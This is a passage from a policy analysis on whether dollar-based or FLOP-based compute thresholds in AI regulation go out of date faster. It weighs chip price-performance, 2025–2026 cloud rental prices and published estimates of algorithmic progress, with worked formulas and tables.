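Some improvements in p involve no new hardware. FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out one step in a language model, saves time without reducing the number of operations counted. It therefore raises capability at a dollar threshold but not at a FLOP threshold. Better software can raise capability at a dollar threshold in two ways, by reducing the number of operations developers need and by performing operations faster.

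Cheaper computing can also lead to better methods by letting companies run more experiments and try more ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that final runs are also a minority of spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

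This weakens Heim and Koessler's argument over longer periods. Cheaper chips don't change the risk at a FLOP threshold on the day they go on sale, but they raise it later if they help researchers find better methods. Suppose that algorithmic progress grows as p^e, where p is price-performance, other things being equal. Capability then grows as p^e at a FLOP threshold and as p^(1+e) at a dollar threshold. If e is one half, doubling p multiplies capability by about 1.4 at the FLOP threshold and 2.8 at the dollar threshold. Cheaper hardware therefore makes both thresholds go out of date, but the dollar threshold still does so faster, by the same factor of two for each doubling of p.

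The strength of the link remains uncertain. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how many operations it took to develop each. Excluding innovations that needed almost none, that number grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Price-performance improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so most of the increase must have come from larger budgets. About half of the 36 innovations needed no more operations than training GPT-2, a model from 2019. But Barnett counted only experiments reported in the original papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale.

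Newer evidence suggests the link may be getting stronger, because computing now also runs AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but gained little after a few thousand dollars, so more computing produces more research, but not in proportion.

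A deeper problem is that a may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, the paper estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold from all the methods it studied, compared with less than 100-fold for small runs.

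Estimates of algorithmic progress often leave out the possibility that better methods help some sizes of training run more than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, assumes in its main calculation that they help runs of every size equally, but acknowledges that the gain might instead grow with compute.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the formulas need a different value of a for each size of run. A FLOP threshold fixes the size, so uncovered developers get only the improvements that work at that size. Under a dollar threshold, the largest uncovered run keeps growing, so developers can also use methods that help only in larger runs. The dollar threshold would then go out of date faster, relative to the FLOP threshold, than price-performance alone implies. The leaders, who have the largest runs, would pull further ahead in capability than the ratio of operations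 suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme version. In place of capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training operations, they consider:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only until A exceeds T. Under a FLOP threshold, T can never exceed F, so capability would stop rising at F × F. A dollar threshold would impose no such ceiling as long as computing kept getting cheaper. Nobody proposes this as a realistic model, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used networks of at most 29 million parameters and tested no methods newer than 2023. But the model shows that a FLOP threshold might limit capability for longer than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress imply.

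Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on this. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because their employers were planning large runs. If they faced a lasting limit on computing, they might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. A legal threshold is a weaker constraint than a shortage of chips, since a developer may cross it by accepting the duties that follow. Even so, heavier duties give developers more reason to find methods that work just below the threshold.

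## How quickly computing gets cheaper

A dollar threshold and a FLOP threshold diverge only as fast as price-performance, p, changes. Since the debate over SB 1047, the computing power a dollar buys in chips has risen a lot, but renting chips has not become cheaper. At cloud prices, a run of 10^26 operations probably cost more in late 2026 than in early 2024.

### The price of 10^26 operations

For a rented chip, price-performance depends on the chip's speed, its rent and how well the developer uses it:

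p = top speed × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly rent

Utilisation is the share of the chip's top speed that a training run achieves, and the 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which take up 16 binary digits each. At 40% utilisation, one chip's hourly output is:

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 operations

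A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. The run would cost $100 million if the rent fell to about $1.42 an hour.

In 2024 Clark assumed the same chip, utilisation and rent, but with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. His estimate was $69 million before adding his allowance for failed work. He also priced the run at $119 million on the older A100, using 16-bit numbers, 60% utilisation and a rent of 80 cents. So 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, but only under some of the reasonable assumptions.

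Clark also warns that the speed advertised on Nvidia's data sheet is twice the one he used because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that generally doesn't help in training. Relying on that figure would mistakenly halve the estimated cost.

DeepSeek's V3 model provides a check against a real run. The company reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Assuming a rent of $2, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. With V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule of thumb gives:

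6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A run of 10^26 operations is about 30 times as large and would cost about $170 million at the same rate. Using Zhao and colleagues' count of 250 billion operations per token lowers this to about $150 million. Both figures are close to the $140 million estimate, which supports its number of chip-hours. The agreement is not evidence for the rental price, because DeepSeek also assumed $2 per chip-hour.

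DeepSeek's experience also casts doubt on Clark's $69 million estimate. Even with 8-bit numbers for much of the work, each chip performed only about 1.2 to 1.3 × 10^18 operations an hour, less than half what Clark assumed. The H800's slower links between chips may explain part of the shortfall.

Prices in late 2026 were higher. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, collected posted prices from dozens of cloud companies. In early November, the median on-demand price, which customers pay without a long commitment, was $3.92 an hour for an H100. It was $7.99 for a B200, which belongs to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation and performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations would have cost:

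| Chip and hourly price | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers | 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $3.92 | $275 million | $138 million | Not available |
| B200 at $7.99 | $247 million | $123 million | $62 million |

Nobody renting tens of millions of chip-hours would pay the on-demand price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a mid-October index of completed rentals that put the H100 at $2.74 an hour. At that price, the calculation still gives $192 million with 16-bit numbers. The median price for reserving a B300, a later Blackwell chip about as fast as the B200 with 16-bit numbers, was $5.02 an hour, which gives about $155 million. Both totals are above the $140 million that the same calculation gives with Clark's 2024 rent.

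### What a dollar spent on chips buys

The research institute Epoch AI estimated quarterly sales of 24 kinds of AI chip from 2023 to 2025 and divided the chips' combined performance by the amount buyers spent. After adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the purchase price of a fixed amount of computing halves every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, growth was 45% a year, which is the better figure for a legal threshold set in dollars and not indexed to inflation.

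Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A dollar threshold set at the start of 2023 would have stayed nearly current for 18 months and then gone out of date quickly, at least for developers who bought their own chips.

The price of any one chip falls slowly. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Most of the improvement in performance per dollar comes from new generations of chips, which cost more but are far faster. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance.

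Earlier estimates were lower. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives that rate for leading chips rather than all chips sold, and Epoch AI included the cost of the servers around them. An older Epoch AI study found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, or about 33% and 40% a year.

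Part of the difference comes from how Epoch AI's newest study measures performance. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the number format, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. This prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses less precise numbers. But a chip that is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic still scores higher for that speed, even if developers train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

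By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is about 50% faster than the earlier GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 16-bit. It accounted for more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Comparing only the first and last quarters in Epoch AI's data gives growth of about 40% a year, but counting only the GB300's 16-bit speed lowers this to about 31%. The older estimate of 30% may therefore still be the better guide for developers who do not train with 4-bit numbers.

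Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts speed with 32-bit numbers. Modern training usually uses faster, less precise formats, so the chart can understate how much computing a dollar buys.

Chips are also only part of the cost of computing. A summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. The rest goes to things like buildings and power. If servers offer 49% more computing per dollar and other costs per operation stay the same, the total cost per operation falls by about 20%, and p rises by only 25%. The real gain should be larger, because newer chips also use less electricity per operation.

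### Number formats, utilisation and margins

Number formats affect legal operation counts more than they affect Epoch AI's measure. Neither the EU's count nor SB 1047's adjusts for precision, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many counted operations per dollar, while Epoch AI's measure would show no improvement. At the B200's list price, switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers would cut the cost of a run of 10^26 operations from $247 million to $62 million, which would bring it below a $100 million threshold.

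In practice the saving is smaller, because some steps in training need more precise numbers. DeepSeek's results show that 8-bit arithmetic does not automatically double the speed of a whole run. The gains must also end fairly soon, because a number needs at least a few bits to be useful. A developer already using 8-bit numbers might double the speed once more by moving to 4 bits, but would probably not gain much after that.

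Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives the doubling time for speed within a single number format. New formats and tensor cores (circuits built for the multiplications that dominate AI training) added further gains. The growth in p over the past decade therefore includes some improvements that developers can make only a few times.

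Dollar and FLOP thresholds also give developers different incentives when choosing a number format. A 4-bit operation counts as much toward a FLOP threshold as a 16-bit operation but carries less information. A developer close to a FLOP threshold would therefore do better with higher-precision formats, while one close to a dollar threshold would choose whichever format produced the best model for the money.

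Utilisation can affect training costs as much as a new chip does. Raising it from 40% to 60% lowers the cost of the H100 run at $2 an hour from $140 million to $94 million, about the same gain as a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. Low utilisation can also reduce the advantage of new hardware. A B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on paper, but at 30% utilisation it does 1.7 times as much work as an H100 at 40%. Epoch AI takes speeds from specification sheets and warns that real performance depends heavily on software, memory and the network between chips.

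The last component is profit. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use and pay manufacturers to make them, which avoids most of the margin Nvidia charges. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought about 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. The comparison favors Google because it uses production cost for Google's chip and market price for Nvidia's. But production cost is the relevant figure for a company deciding how large a model to train on its own chips. On this measure, Google was more than two years of average progress ahead of a company that bought from Nvidia.

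Cloud companies also add a margin. In Epoch AI's data, a GB200 offered about 76% more performance per dollar than an H100 at the end of 2025. At Sarı's November 2026 list prices, renters got only about 12% more performance per dollar from the closely related B200 than from the H100, so most of the benefit of the newer chip was going to its owners.

### When rents go up

Chip rents depend on demand as well as on what chips cost to make. After a shortage in 2023 and 2024, competition brought rents down. The market research firm TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that the rent of one Nvidia chip fell from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later. Smaller companies cut their prices, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept theirs largely unchanged.

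SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025. It then rose almost 40%, to $2.35 by March 2026, though most people in the industry had expected it to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

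Demand was one cause, especially from AI agents, which use a great deal of computing on long tasks. Supply was another. Prices for some kinds of memory rose to four or five times what they had been a year before, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies responded by delaying or abandoning new data centres, which made the shortage worse.

During such a shortage, a dollar threshold becomes stricter. On a one-year contract with the assumptions above, $100 million bought about 8.4 × 10^25 operations in October 2025 but only 6.1 × 10^25 in March 2026, so the largest run a developer could complete under a $100 million threshold shrank by more than a quarter in five months. Better methods could still have made the resulting model more capable. Over the same months, the cost of reaching 10^26 operations rose from $119 million to $165 million, so small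 developers became less likely to reach a FLOP threshold at that level by accident.

Prices for newer chips rose even more sharply. The investor Tunguz reported that the B200's price on one rental index went from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. At 40% utilisation, that increase raises the cost of 10^26 operations in 16-bit numbers from $71 million to $153 million. Under a rule like SB 1047's, which used the price at the start of training, the same run would have been under the $100 million line if it began in early March but over it if it began in mid-April.

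Rents stayed high into the autumn. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026) found that several companies raised list prices in October, reversing the declines of 2025. In Sarı's figures, the median on-demand price for a fixed group of mainstream chips, released between 2020 and 2023, rose about 19%, from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06, so old hardware does eventually lose its value.

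If rents had kept pace with chip progress of 30% to 49% a year, the $140 million run of early 2024 would have cost about $50 million to $70 million by November 2026. The actual figures were two to five times as high. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, a year's rent for an H100 came to $24,000, nearly as much as the chip cost in 2025. The owner also had to pay for the rest of the server, the building and the power, but the rent was still very high for a chip launched in 2022.

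By the end of November there were signs that the chip shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had appeared within weeks. Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI* that SpaceX, which rents out part of its large stock of chips, had cut its Blackwell rents by nearly 30%. Shortages like this one delay a dollar threshold from going out of date but may not prevent it. If supply catches up with demand, rents could fall quickly towards the cost of running the newest chips, and a dollar threshold could become as outdated in a few months as it otherwise would in several years.

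The price of using AI is a poor guide to the cost of training it, because the two can move in opposite directions. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, showed that the price of tokens, which customers pay to use finished models, fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed token prices down.

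### Which price is the average?

SB 1047 relied on an average cloud price, but in October and November 2026 several prices could have counted as the average. The table applies each to an H100 run with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. The spot price, for capacity that the cloud company can take back at short notice, is estimated by taking Sarı's typical discount of 46% off the on-demand median.

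| Price of an H100 | Per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations bought by $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, estimated | $2.11 | $148 million | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| Completed rentals | $2.74 | $192 million | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Reserved, median | $3.26 | $229 million | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| On demand, median | $3.92 | $275 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| On demand, Amazon | $6.88 | $483 million | 2.1 × 10^25 |

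Choosing the reserved median instead of the on-demand median changes the result by a factor of 1.2, or about half a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. At the same rate, the gap between on-demand and spot prices equals about a year and a half of progress, and the gap between Amazon's price and the spot price equals about three years, or four and a half at 30% a year. A vague definition of "average" can therefore shift a dollar threshold more than several years of falling chip prices would.

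The easiest prices to find are the least relevant to large training runs. According to SemiAnalysis, customers rent most capacity on contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. AI labs often commit to four or five years at a time. Posted prices tend to change only after contract prices have moved, so an average of them could lag behind the market by months. Spot prices are normally lower than other prices, but this can change in a shortage. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market.

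An average also depends on which chips it includes. At Sarı's on-demand medians, 10^26 operations cost $275 million on the H100 but about $430 million on the A100, which is slower for its price. Including more old chips in the average would therefore raise the estimated cost of the same run. Prices for a single chip also vary widely. Sarı found the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, offered for $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, although the offers differed in what else they included. A median that gives each company equal weight will differ from an average weighted by sales, since a few companies make much of the sales.

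A legislature could avoid much of this by naming a published index, a chip and a contract length, so that two developers would get the same price on the same day. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, for example, describes hourly indexes for the A100, H100 and B200 that combine posted prices with surveys of contracts. The law would still need a rule for replacing the chip as it aged, because an index tied to the H100 would miss most of the improvement from new generations of chips.

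## How quickly better methods cut the computing needed

Developers have kept finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, whereas chip rents rise as well as fall. These savings make both dollar and FLOP thresholds go out of date, as the earlier formulas showed. Their pace is much less certain than the price of computing. Published estimates of the yearly saving range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold, partly because researchers have measured different things.

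### Measuring the saving

The usual way to estimate a is to pick a performance level, find the fewest operations needed to reach it in successive years, and divide the earlier figure by the later one.

Researchers often report the result as a halving time, which converts to a yearly factor:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

Hernandez and Brown applied this method to image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, which put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. They retrained later networks and recorded when each one matched AlexNet. To count the operations needed to reach that point, they multiplied the operations per photograph by the number of photographs processed. Unlike the ResNet-50 cost comparison, this count does not depend on prices.

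By 2019, EfficientNet could match AlexNet with 44 times fewer operations, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations in each pass. The number of operations needed therefore halved about every 16 months, which is a fall by a factor of 1.7 a year.

Small choices affect this figure. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through its data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Counting only those 62 lowers the total gain from 44-fold to 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the adjustments made to the newer networks shrank during training, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold but made little difference to final accuracy.

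The choice of accuracy target can matter far more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports halving times for several accuracy levels on a stricter test that allows only one guess. At 60% accuracy the halving time was 7.7 months, or about 3-fold a year. At 88% it was 0.67 months, equivalent to about 250,000-fold a year. Only recent models had reached 88%, so that figure reflects a short burst of progress and can't be projected forward. The paper's main estimate, from a statistical model of many networks, was a halving every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year.

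Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the statistical approach to language models. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard samples of text and fitted a scaling law of this form:

loss = k ÷ (effective parameters)^α + m ÷ (effective tokens)^β

Here k, m, α and β are constants. The formula represents better methods as a fixed percentage growth each year in effective parameters and tokens, even if the real numbers stay the same. The fit gives the growth rates, which together show how quickly the computing needed for a given loss falls.

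Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. The often-quoted factor of 2.8 comes from rounding the halving time to eight months. When they combined their ten best-fitting formulas, the central estimate barely changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Halving every 1.5 months would be a 256-fold reduction a year.

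This method also can't separate better algorithms from better training text. That matters little for a legal threshold, because a developer below the threshold benefits from both, and *a* includes both. A more serious problem is that models grew as methods improved, so the data show little about how an old method would have performed in a large run. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement left after subtracting the effect of computing, much as economists estimate productivity. Any error in the assumed effect of computing therefore becomes an error in *a*.

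Ho has since become less confident. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which he wrote, gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 for the same study after an update to its data. It also discusses the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 study assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is clearly false, and correcting it could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

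### Experiments on small models

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change the method while keeping everything else the same. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra computing it then needed. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older LSTM design, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Combining the benefits claimed for individual inventions can therefore exaggerate progress considerably.

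Their extrapolated gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 averages 2.1-fold a year, somewhat below Ho and colleagues' estimate. For small training runs, the gain was less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. The rates differ because 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from switching to the transformer and from better balancing parameters and training text, both of which help more in larger runs.

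This makes the measured rate depend on which old method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2-fold, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably avoid most of this distortion by comparing their methods every few months. The distortion still affects the long historical estimates that lawmakers use.

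In a later experiment, Patel and Han (2026) found that most of the recent gain came from data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained models with different combinations of training recipes and text collections, using one published recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer text cut the computing needed 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

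A run of 10^26 operations is ten million times larger than Patel and Han's, and their result could change in either direction at that scale. They expect careful text selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer material. Training recipes may matter more, because much of the research on them has gone into making very large runs possible. The experiment also used only public methods, and the leading companies keep their best ones private.

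### Why newer estimates are higher

Ho's best guess is that better methods cut the computing needed about 10-fold a year once later training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He admits that his guess might change from day to day. He based it on several studies, most of which put the yearly factor between 3 and 20. In all of them, gains from later training were hard to measure.

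*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the largest estimate. For each of several capability levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that set a new low for the computing needed to reach it. A weighted average of the slopes showed the computing needed falling about 60-fold a year, or halving every two months. The weights were subjective, and Ho lists Scher's overall guess as 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

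Trend lines like these are often based on only a handful of models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year.

Distillation can also inflate the measured rate. In an early case Ho describes, a distilled model kept 97% of its parent's abilities and took 3% of the computing, not counting the parent's training. The EU's count also leaves out the parent's training, so distillation does lower the count for a developer near the EU threshold. But someone must first train the parent, so distillation helps developers catch up more than it helps the leaders advance.

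A simpler comparison gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the usual relationship between training compute and MMLU scores to estimate progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

Prices for using models offer another check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. It put algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year after restricting the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as agreement with the training estimates. It supports them only indirectly, since a method can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

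| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image networks, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 1.6 with a shorter AlexNet run |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | Not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | At most 1.5 for small runs |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 |
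| *The Price of Progress* | Prices for using open models | 3 | Not given |
| Ho | Personal judgement, including later training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Cheapest models at each capability level | 60 | Own overall guess: 20 (2 to 200) |

Averages also hide large differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same capability. If the computing needed falls 2.8-fold a year, a 61-fold difference equals four years of progress.

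Magic, a small AI company, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations, for roughly $500,000. A run ten times larger, at about $4 million, predicted text better than any open base model. Magic calculates that matching that result with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million. The saving relative to V4 Pro varied by test, at 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematics.

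Magic's result applies to models before any later training and does not show that the whole field improved 50-fold. But a legislature worried about dangerous capabilities has to consider the most efficient developer below the threshold as well as the average one.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The newest evidence shows a sharp change in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of pretraining loss and proposed it as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The record gives the log-perplexity, or average error in predicting the next token, of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

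METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that a is growing sevenfold a year, or seven times as fast as before. To estimate a from loss, one needs a scaling law and the number of operations each model took. Suppose that R is the part of the loss that further training could still remove, and that it shrinks in proportion to effective compute raised to the power −0.1. Gundlach and colleagues measured a similar exponent, 0.093, for small transformers. Then:

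growth in effective compute = (R ÷ (R − fall in loss))^10

A fall of 0.156 means that effective compute grew about 5.5-fold if R is 1, and about 42-fold if R is 0.5. These values are only illustrations, but they show how much the result depends on R, which can't be worked out from the slope.

To find the gain from better methods, the growth in actual operations has to be factored out of the total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at about 5-fold a year for the largest models. If OpenAI's runs grew at that rate, the efficiency of its methods grew 1.1-fold in one case and about 8-fold in the other. The same fall in loss could therefore reflect almost no improvement in methods or a very rapid one.

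OpenAI's runs may well have grown faster than that in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the fall came from more computing and part from improvements researchers had found earlier, and extending the 2026 slope into later years would exaggerate the pace of new methods. The explanation is plausible, though gw does not claim to know it is true.

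There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that the test sample was small and that the figures may not account for a change OpenAI made after GPT-4 in how it splits text into tokens. That change would mainly distort the slow early period, so it probably doesn't explain the sharp fall in 2026.

Pretraining loss also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the models became much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the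 results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, emphasises that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage at all.

Computing at the time of use further complicates the estimate, because a model that works longer on each answer can do better without any more training operations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time developers began using more computing per answer and more reinforcement learning. Those changes arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain to credit to better training methods.

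METR also provides more direct evidence that progress has sped up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. If the whole speed-up applied to methods, a yearly factor of 3 would become 9, because doubling the pace squares the factor, and the range would be about 4 to 27. These are upper estimates, since METR's estimate concerns AI progress in general.

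### A range for the calculations

Yearly factors of 2, 3 and 10 cover most of this evidence. A factor of 2 is close to the results of the controlled experiments and is the lower end of Ho's personal interval. A factor of 3 is close to both Ho and colleagues' estimate and the estimate based on prices. A factor of 10 is Ho's personal best guess, which includes later training, and allows for some acceleration in 2026.

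| Yearly growth in a | Halving time | Operations needed after two years to match a starting-year run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (slow) | 12 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 (central) | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 (fast) | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^24 |

The central value is 3 because two different kinds of evidence support it. It may be too low for 2026, because it comes mostly from older models and largely leaves out training done after the main run. If a law's threshold applies only to the main run, later training raises capability without adding to the computing that counts, so a higher factor is appropriate.

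The fast value is more believable over a year or two than over a decade. Ho points out that a 10-fold gain each year would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and do not look that different. Scher's 60-fold yearly gain is even harder to sustain. After two years at that pace, matching a run of 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than half the total for the small 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example.

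## Which line lasts longer

The capability of a model trained right at a FLOP threshold grows by a factor of a each year, where a is the yearly gain from algorithmic progress. At a dollar threshold, it grows by p × a, where p is the yearly gain in operations per dollar. The table uses a p of 1.35, which is towards the lower end of the 30% to 49% a year that chips have improved.

| Yearly growth in a | Capability at a FLOP line doubles in | Capability at a dollar line doubles in | Three-year growth, FLOP line | Three-year growth, dollar line |
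|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 15.7 months | 10.0 months | 4.9-fold | 12-fold |
| 2 | 12.0 months | 8.4 months | 8-fold | 20-fold |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 5.9 months | 27-fold | 66-fold |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 3.2 months | 1,000-fold | 2,460-fold |

The value of 1.7 is Hernandez and Brown's estimate for image networks, and the others are the slow, central and fast values from the previous section.

In every row, the strongest uncovered model has about 2.5 times as much effective compute after three years under the dollar threshold as under the FLOP threshold. That difference is worth more time when methods improve slowly. Suppose a legislature can tolerate a tenfold rise in capability at the line. If a grows 3-fold a year, a FLOP threshold lasts 25 months and a dollar threshold 20. At 1.7-fold a year they last 52 and 33 months, and at 10-fold a year 12 months and just under 11. In general:

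life of a FLOP line ÷ life of a dollar line = 1 + (ln p ÷ ln a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and p and a are the yearly factors. The FLOP threshold lasts 57% longer than the dollar threshold in the slowest case, 27% longer in the central case and 13% longer in the fastest. If methods improve tenfold a year, the difference is about six weeks.

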